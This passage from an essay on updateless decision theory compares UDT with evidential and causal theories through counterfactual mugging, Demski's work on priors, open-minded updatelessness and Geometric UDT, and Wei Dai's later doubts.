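She may have one if she actually made the commitment. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, argues that a person who acts on an earlier decision is still in rational control, not controlled by a mechanism she set up earlier, and that the decision seems to have authority over what she does. This fits a hitchhiker who decided in the desert to pay the driver, but not someone who first hears about counterfactual mugging after the coin has landed tails and has never made a general commitment. She *would have* committed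 herself if someone had asked in time, but that isn't the same as having done so. Similarly, someone who wants her umbrella today because it is raining can't demand it for $10 on the grounds that she would have sold it for that yesterday.

Two academic theories reach similar verdicts but differ on this point. Under *resolute choice*, which Edward McClennen defended in 1990, an agent adopts a plan and carries it out even if another act later looks better. This supports paying the driver, and also taking one transparent box if she planned to do so before she looked. It gives her no reason to pay the mugger if she had no plan for that case. Bermúdez (2010) objects that resolute choice seems compelling when we assess a whole sequence of choices, but an agent has to choose from within the sequence, where it can't guide her.

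Under Meacham's cohesive decision theory, the agent pays the mugger because she would have wanted, at the start of her life, to bind herself to paying. She pays even if she never made a plan and hears about the game too late. The theory has causal and evidential versions. The evidential version is very close to updateless EDT, since it also evaluates the agent's responses as evidence and uses her initial probabilities.

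The causal and evidential versions of cohesive theory lead to different choices if the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born. Suppose a 99% accurate predictor used records of her ancestors to decide whether to fill Newcomb's opaque box. Under the causal version, she takes both boxes, because binding herself at birth would have been too late to affect what was in the box. Under the evidential version, she takes only the opaque box, because binding herself to do so would still have been good evidence that it was full.

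Under either version, an agent doesn't wish she could bind herself, because she already acts as if she had. But cohesive decision theory is a theory of rational acts, so *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* objects that it implies, as functional decision theory does, that choosing to burn to death in Bomb is rational.

### When the reasons come apart

In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Stastny (2023) asks why someone who isn't already an updateless agent should start acting like one. There are four possible reasons, and they don't apply in the same cases. Two variations on counterfactual mugging show the differences. In one, the agent is "born into" the problem, so she had no chance to commit before the predictor asked for money. In the other, the predictor uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin and asks for money if the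 digit is even. Once the agent learns that the digit is even, she knows it could never have been odd.

| Her reason for acting like an updateless agent | Does it apply if she is born into the problem? | Does it apply if the predictor uses a digit of π? |
|---|---|---|
| She committed herself earlier | No | Yes, if she didn't yet know the digit |
| She cares about what happens in the other case | Yes | Only if she cares about impossible worlds |
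| She may be a simulation | Yes | Unclear |
| She has rejected the theories that update | Yes | Depends on the prior she adopts |

An agent with the first reason will behave differently depending on which theory she followed when she committed. Suppose the predictor made the forecast before she committed. If she followed CDT, she had no reason to commit to paying in such cases, because the commitment couldn't affect the forecast. If she followed EDT, she pays, because the commitment was still evidence about the forecast.

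The second reason applies only if she is confident enough that there is a world in which the coin landed heads, or cares about that case for some other reason. If so, EDT can recommend paying without any change to the theory. A commenter on MacAskill's critique describes an agent with the opposite preference, who cares only about the instance of herself that is now choosing. Suppose this agent sees a bomb and thinks she may be the predictor's simulation. If she is simulated, her choice doesn't matter to her, and if she is real, Left will kill her, so she takes Right. UDT can't represent this preference, because it assigns utilities to histories of the world without marking which person in them is her.

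The third reason is the simulation argument, which has the limits already described. Stastny adds that a predictor could simulate an agent who reasons like her but wants something else. If she wanted paperclips and the simulation wanted staplers, neither would have a reason to help the other, even though the predictor's forecast might be just as accurate.

Stastny thinks the case for UDT gets most of its strength from the fourth reason, especially from the trouble that updating theories have with self-locating beliefs, such as the Dutch books against Sleeping Beauty. But an agent who rejects those theories still has to decide which prior to use, and whether to ignore mathematical facts that she has always known. The trouble also doesn't refute an evidentialist who thinks that better self-locating beliefs would solve it.

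### What belongs to a decision problem?

In *Coherent Care*, Demski argues that the "different question" view depends on too narrow an idea of a decision problem. He calls an agent's beliefs at one moment, together with the acts available to her, a *decision-point*. For example, "You see a full box; do you take one box or both?" describes a decision-point. He defines a *decision problem* as a process that can take any decision procedure, consults it at one or more decision-points, and results in a world with a certain utility.

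In the transparent boxes problem, the agent's procedure runs twice if she sees a full box, first when the predictor works out what she would do on seeing one, and again when she chooses. If we start from the full box, we leave out the first run. Demski proposes judging a procedure by its average results over the whole process. One-boxing then wins, and he concludes that the theories can't both be right.

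He requires that the agent's beliefs be calibrated, as the traditional smoking lesion's are not, and considers two definitions:

- *Observation calibration*: at each consultation, her probabilities match the true ones given what she observes. The predictor may ask what she would do after an observation that never happens.
- *Subjective-state calibration*: whenever the process consults her with certain beliefs, those beliefs match how often things turn out that way. The predictor can't consult an agent who is certain that the box is full if the box may be empty. The predictor has to consult one who knows only that it looks full and that she may be imaginary.

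Under observation calibration, UDT gives the best procedure for any problem, and an agent who updates may do worse. Under subjective-state calibration, an agent who updates has the information she needs to choose well, as in the simulation cases. Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to allow more problems, but he says he might come to think the two are equally expressive.

A defender of EDT could therefore adopt subjective-state calibration. She could also accept Demski's definition of a decision problem but reject his way of scoring it. She can agree that the predictor consulted her procedure earlier, and that this affected what she now sees, without agreeing that she should now choose the act with the best average over the whole process. Demski's conclusion follows only if one already accepts that standard.

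She can also point out that UDT needs information that a decision point doesn't contain. Suppose one process always sends an agent to the mugger, while another is equally likely to send her to the mugger or to the rival who gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay. In both, the agent may find herself facing the mugger after tails, with exactly the same beliefs about her situation. Paying is the better policy in the first process, with an expected gain of $4,950 compared with nothing for refusing. In the second, refusing is better, with an expected gain of $5,000 compared with $2,475 for paying. A procedure that uses only the agent's current beliefs must give the same answer in both, so it can't choose the better policy each time. Demski accepts this as a drawback of UDT, since the agent has to supply a prior of her own. EDT doesn't need one once she has her current probabilities.

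Another of Demski's arguments doesn't rely on averages. He thinks an agent is a collection of decisions with a common purpose, much as an animal's skin, teeth and heart all help keep it alive. Good advice shouldn't set these decisions against one another. One way to make this precise is to say that a procedure fails if some alternative would be better as judged from every decision-point.

Suppose a predictor asks for $100 however a coin lands, and pays the agent $10,000 if she would have paid had it landed the other way. She gains $9,900 if she would pay either way, and nothing if she would refuse either way. Refusing therefore fails Demski's test, but EDT usually passes it. After tails, EDT recommends paying if that raises her probability that she would have paid on heads by more than one percentage point, and most people would expect their two responses to be at least that closely linked.

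In ordinary counterfactual mugging, the test doesn't favour either theory, because paying leaves the agent who sees tails $100 worse off and so isn't an improvement for everyone. Demski suggests that an agent might treat how the coin landed as relevant to what she values, because she wants things to go well in the real world and not in some other one. She could then refuse to pay without being in conflict with herself. On this picture, which he says he hasn't fully worked out, an agent who updates on everything treats every fact as relevant to what she values, and a fully updateless agent is certain of her values from the start.

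## Which prior should an updateless agent use?

EDT needs only the agent's current probabilities, but UDT also needs her prior. She may have abandoned that prior long ago, and a different prior can lead her to a different choice.

In counterfactual mugging, let h be the prior probability of heads. If the predictor is never wrong, refusing is worth nothing and paying is worth

10,000h − 100(1 − h) = 10,100h − 100

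So paying is better if h is more than 1/101, or about 1%. Suppose one agent started with h = 0.5 and another with h = 0.005. Both have now seen tails, so both give heads a probability of zero, and they may agree about everything else. Under EDT, both refuse. Under UDT, the first agent pays because the expected value of paying is $4,950 under her prior, while the second refuses because it is −$49.50 under hers.

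Neither of them can recover her prior from her current beliefs. Once heads has a probability of zero, her current probabilities don't show whether it used to be 0.5 or 0.005.

### Learning which problem one faces

Discussions of UDT usually take the prior from the description of the puzzle. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) points out that this takes more work than it seems. Newcomb's problem comes with a usable prior, but counterfactual mugging starts with a coin that has already landed tails. To apply UDT, we have to go back to before the toss and assign heads a probability of 1/2.

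A real agent would have started with a much broader prior and learned from experience that she was facing the mugger. A broad prior often does no harm, since she can choose a policy that depends on what she learns, as with Dai's urn. But the usual verdict, that she should pay the mugger, holds only if no other possibility in that prior gives her a strong enough reason to refuse.

In Demski's Lizard World example, the agent's prior gives her a 1/2 chance of ending up on Earth and a 1/2 chance of ending up among lizards who pay R dollars to anyone whose policy is to choose as an updating agent would. A policy of paying the mugger is worth 0.5 × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × R, so she refuses if R is more than $4,950. As with the mugger's rival, she has to count the lizards even if she has spent her whole life on Earth. If their prior probability were only one in a million,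 a reward of about $5 billion would be enough to make her refuse.

A commenter on the essay objected that ordinary Bayesians have the same trouble, since someone might start out confident that a god who never intervenes on Earth will reward her after death for not eating apples. Demski replied that an agent who updates can at least lower the probability of such a god in response to evidence, whereas an updateless agent gives the lizards the same weight whatever evidence it sees. He also doubted that a prior favouring simple hypotheses would exclude them. The commenter's suggestion that a *reasonable* prior would give the lizards very little weight is still fair, but then we need to know what makes a prior reasonable.

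Proofs that one decision theory outperforms another don't help us choose a prior. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) ranks theories by the expected utility of the agents who follow them, and places CDT above EDT. The ranking assumes that the agents' models of their situation are correct, and that a theory affects their utility only through the acts it recommends.

### The same coin every week

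Demski also imagines a predictor who returns every week and asks for another $100, always based on the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, the agent would have received $10,000 for each week in which she would have paid after tails. Each week's deal is worth $4,950 by her prior, so under UDT she always pays. After a hundred weeks she has paid $10,000 because of what she would have received after heads, even though she has known all along that the coin landed tails.

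One remedy is to apply UDT to the beliefs she held at some earlier time, and to let that earlier time move forward without limit. For example, if she always uses her beliefs from ten weeks ago, she pays ten times and then stops, because by then she has known for ten weeks that the coin landed tails. If the predictor tossed a new coin every week, she would keep paying after tails, because her ten-week-old beliefs would never include the result of the new toss.

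Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires this. Stopping brings back some of the inconsistency that UDT is supposed to remove, because before the toss she would have wanted to bind herself to pay in the eleventh week too. Another commenter said the weekly visits are like a single mugging with a recurring payment. The comparison seems right if money is worth the same to her each week, so someone who thinks she should pay once needs a further reason to let her stop.

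### A digit of π instead of a coin

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (Nesov, 2009) replaced the coin with a mathematical fact. The predictor tells the agent that the 10,000th decimal digit of π is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have given her $10,000, provided she would have paid if it were even.

Nesov's predictor looks for the step in her reasoning where she works out whether the digit is even, replaces the result with "even", and checks whether she then pays. This defeats a policy of paying only if the digit is odd. Without the replacement, that policy would be ideal, because if the digit were odd, the predictor's simulation of her would calculate this, realise that she was in a simulation, and pay. If it were even, the real agent would calculate this and keep her $100.

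A commenter asked what the agent should do if the predictor used the number 0 instead of a distant digit of π, and argued that there is no objective answer to what she would do if 1 were even. Nesov thought the two cases differed only in degree, because the agent's knowledge of the digit comes from a single calculation, which the predictor can alter, while her knowledge that 1 is odd affects much more of her thinking. The commenter accepted that there is a definite answer to what she would do if someone *told* her the digit was even, so the objection doesn't apply to a predictor who asks only that question.

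If her prior gives the digit an equal chance of being odd or even, paying is worth $4,950, as before. If her prior already contains the digits of π, paying is worth −$100. Whether she should pay therefore depends on how much mathematics her prior contains.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that she should keep the ignorant prior permanently. Suppose she can't yet calculate the digit, but she can write a program that will face the predictor in her place with enough computing power to calculate it. Deciding whether the program should pay is equivalent to deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. She would take that bet, so she writes a program that pays even after it has calculated the digit. If she wants her own later choices to match what she would have programmed, she must also pay, even when the answer is as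 obvious to her as 2 + 2 = 4.

But she can't compare policies without mathematics. If her prior left all of arithmetic open, she couldn't tell that 5,000 − 50 is more than zero. She could adopt a policy of acting on the results of her calculations, much as she acted on the draws from the urn, but she needs some mathematics to see that this policy is good. So she has reason to know a lot except when the mugger arrives, when she has reason to know very little.

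*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) assumes that an agent who can't compute the digit should pay, and contrasts her with a "smart" agent. *Open problem thin logical priors* poses the problem of finding a computable prior that has sensible beliefs about what would follow from each choice but contains only a fixed set of logical facts. It also describes the agent's probabilities as a "caring measure", meaning how much she cares about each possible world. On that reading, an agent who pays because of a digit of π cares about worlds that are logically impossible.

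A reviewer of Demski's essay proposes keeping the prior for physical facts but updating on logical ones. An agent who did this would pay when the predictor used a coin and refuse when it used a digit she could calculate. That matches many people's intuitions, but the argument about the program still applies, because before she calculated the digit, she would want to write a program that pays.

### Possibilities the agent never considered

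Her prior may also leave out an important possibility. Someone learning a board game, for example, might not know one of its rules, and so have no probability for what happens when another player uses it. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what an updateless agent should do when she becomes aware of such a possibility after settling on a policy.

Their example is a game of Chicken. A perfect predictor dares or swerves, and Alice sees its move before choosing to dare or swerve herself. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare and crash. A normal predictor swerves if it expects her to dare whatever it does, and dares if it expects her to swerve in response. Alice therefore plans always to dare. Then the predictor dares, which she had thought couldn't happen under this plan. It occurs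 to her that some predictors are "crazy" and dare no matter what.

A *closed-minded* updateless agent would keep to the plan and crash. An *open-minded* one asks what prior she should have started with, now that she knows about crazy predictors, and follows the policy that is best by that prior among those she can still carry out. If she thinks she should have given crazy predictors a probability c, then

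Always dare: −10c

Swerve if the predictor dares: −1

She swerves if c is more than 1/10. For example, if she divides her prior equally between normal and crazy predictors, she compares −5 with −1 and swerves.

This differs from updating. Suppose she decides that c should have been 0.05. Always daring is then worth −0.5, so she dares, even though only a crazy predictor would have dared against that policy, so she can be certain of a crash. An agent who updated would compare −10 with −1 and swerve. Open-minded updatelessness lets her correct a prior that left something out, but she may still have to accept a loss she foresees.

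A normal predictor can exploit an open-minded agent. If it foresees that she will think of crazy predictors and swerve once it dares, it will dare, and she will get −1 instead of 0. She could refuse to revise her plan whenever someone might exploit the revision, but in this example she would then crash into every crazy predictor. If c is 0.5, she loses 5 on average with that policy, whereas she would lose 1 by swerving. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always be both unexploitable and *ex ante* optimal by her revised prior, and they prefer optimality. When a reader objected that revoking a commitment gives up value, they replied that she gives up no expected value by the prior she now thinks she should have had.

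They don't settle what that prior should be. Under *reverse Bayesianism*, a popular partial answer, she keeps the ratios between her old probabilities when she thinks of a new possibility. If she thought a lost letter was twice as likely to be in her desk as in her bag, and then thinks of the car, she may give the car any probability but must still think the desk twice as likely as the bag. Some philosophers reject this as a general rule, because thinking of a new possibility can be a reason to change those ratios.

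Revising the prior could also amount to updating on evidence. After seeing tails, an agent might decide that she should have given heads a probability of zero from the start. The original proposal doesn't allow this, since she revises only when she becomes aware of a new possibility or finds better principles for setting priors. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, defines the idea more loosely, as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

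Demski would allow more revision because we don't know exactly which prior we endorse. Suppose people want a machine to make decisions for them using their own prior. They can't tell which of two priors that is, but the machine will be able to find out. They would want it to do so and then use the right one, instead of compromising between the two forever. He thinks we are in a similar position because we are still working out which prior to use. This is a good argument against sticking permanently to one's first guess, but it doesn't provide a way to distinguish learning about the correct prior from learning only how the coin landed.

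### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) makes a more definite proposal. He divides the prior into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a negotiation, so that none can lose everything to the others.

He imagines a machine that is to give people what they value, which is either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability. It will soon observe which. If people value rainbows, a universe full of rainbows is worth 100 and one full of puppies is worth nothing. If they value puppies, puppies are worth 90, because they are harder to make, and rainbows are worth nothing. In a second version, whichever thing people value, they also value it in the world where the other hypothesis is true. Demski calls these "nosy neighbor" values. The prior expected utilities are:

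| Policy | People care only about their own world | People care equally about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what they turn out not to value | 0 | 95 |

If people care only about their own world, a machine using UDT learns what they want and makes it. If they care about both worlds, the machine makes rainbows even after learning that they love puppies.

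Under Geometric UDT, the machine starts from what an updating agent would do, which here is to make whatever people turn out to value. It considers only policies under which no hypothesis does worse than this, and chooses the one that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains. This is the *Nash bargaining solution*, a standard rule for dividing the benefits of an agreement. In the second version, making what people value is worth 90 if they love puppies and 100 if they love rainbows. Always making rainbows would change these figures to 0 and 200, so the rule excludes it. No available policy improves both figures, so the machine can make what people value.

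A reader objected that if people care equally about both worlds, the machine should always make rainbows, because they are easier to make. Demski agreed, provided the even split best describes what people want. But if the split describes uncertainty about their true values, he thinks the machine should avoid a policy that would be a catastrophe for people who love puppies. With this reply he gives up the standard usually used to defend UDT, since Geometric UDT scores 95 by the original prior when 100 was available.

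The policy it selects still maximises expected utility under *some* prior. Demski calls this the "fair" prior, as opposed to the "honest" prior the agent started with. The fair prior depends on how she divides the honest one into hypotheses, so the question of which prior to use becomes the question of how to divide the honest prior. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses in counterfactual mugging, paying can only reduce expected utility under the tails hypothesis, so she refuses, as under EDT. If they belong to a single hypothesis, she pays, as under ordinary UDT.

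The starting point for the negotiation matters too. In his earlier essay, Demski sketched a bargain over five visits by the mugger, all based on the same coin. The agent has $500, and the rule maximises the product of her final wealth after heads and after tails, without requiring that both improve on refusal:

| Times she would pay | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
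| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

She pays twice and then stops. This matches the intuition that one payment is reasonable and endless payments are not, but the result depends on the negotiation starting from having nothing. If it started from the $500 she would keep by refusing, she would never pay.

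Demski acknowledges another difficulty, which arises when two hypotheses are exactly opposed, so that any policy that does better under one does worse under the other. The product of the gains can then never rise above zero, even if some policy would do better under every other hypothesis, and the rule ranks such a policy as equal to the starting point.

### Would she keep her own rule?

An agent who trusts her original prior will want to prevent herself from revising it later. This would be a strong objection to the open-minded proposals if UDT agents reliably kept their own rule, but in 2024 Demski knew of no theorem showing that they would. The results Demski and colleagues sketched in 2025 hold only under certain conditions.

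A commenter on Demski's essay argued that updateless EDT in particular would fail. An agent's decision next year may be evidence about things that her decision today is not evidence about, such as what other people will decide next year. Today she has no reason to want her later self to act on those correlations, so she would prefer that self to follow a different rule. Demski replied that one could assume the correlations stay the same, but admitted that this is a big assumption. The problem arises because updateless EDT treats a policy as evidence, and what a policy is evidence of can depend on when she chooses it.

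*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* objects on more practical grounds that updateless agents will probably do worse on average in complex environments, because a bad prior can trap them and because they will fail to coordinate with one another more often. It accepts that an agent should be updateless if it only wants to maximise expected utility by a given prior.

### Dai's doubts

By 2023 Dai himself was "really not sure at this point whether UDT is even on the right track". He thought it might have been better to present UDT's ideas as showing that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised, rather than as a clear advance. He listed several open problems, including how to avoid updating on logical facts and whether to handle them with conditional probabilities or counterfactuals.

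Some problems concern an updateless agent's preferences. UDT can't express a special concern for the person who happens to be *me*, although people seem to have one. It also replaces questions about self-locating belief with questions about preference. Suppose Sleeping Beauty is offered a bet at each waking that wins $1 on tails and loses $1.50 on heads. If she cares about her total winnings, accepting is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1.5 = $0.25. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, accepting is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −$0.25. She no longer has to choose between halfing and thirding, but Dai asks where the preference for totals or averages comes from.

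Another of his puzzles is a population in which most people follow UDT and a few follow CDT. They play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, without knowing which theory the other player follows. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray, and if only one betrays, the betrayer gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If 90% of the population follow UDT, they average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 by cooperating, compared with 1 if they all betray. So they cooperate, and the CDT followers, who betray, average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. A CDT follower in this population has no reason to wish she followed UDT. One can reply that she is only exploiting other people's mistaken belief that she probably decides as they do, but the example still shows that becoming updateless isn't always an improvement.

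Dai also discussed the choice of a prior with a researcher who thinks it is subjective. On that view, an agent tends to do well in the kinds of world to which its prior assigns high probability, and no prior is best in every kind of world. Dai said he would find a subjective or arbitrary answer "pretty unsatisfying".
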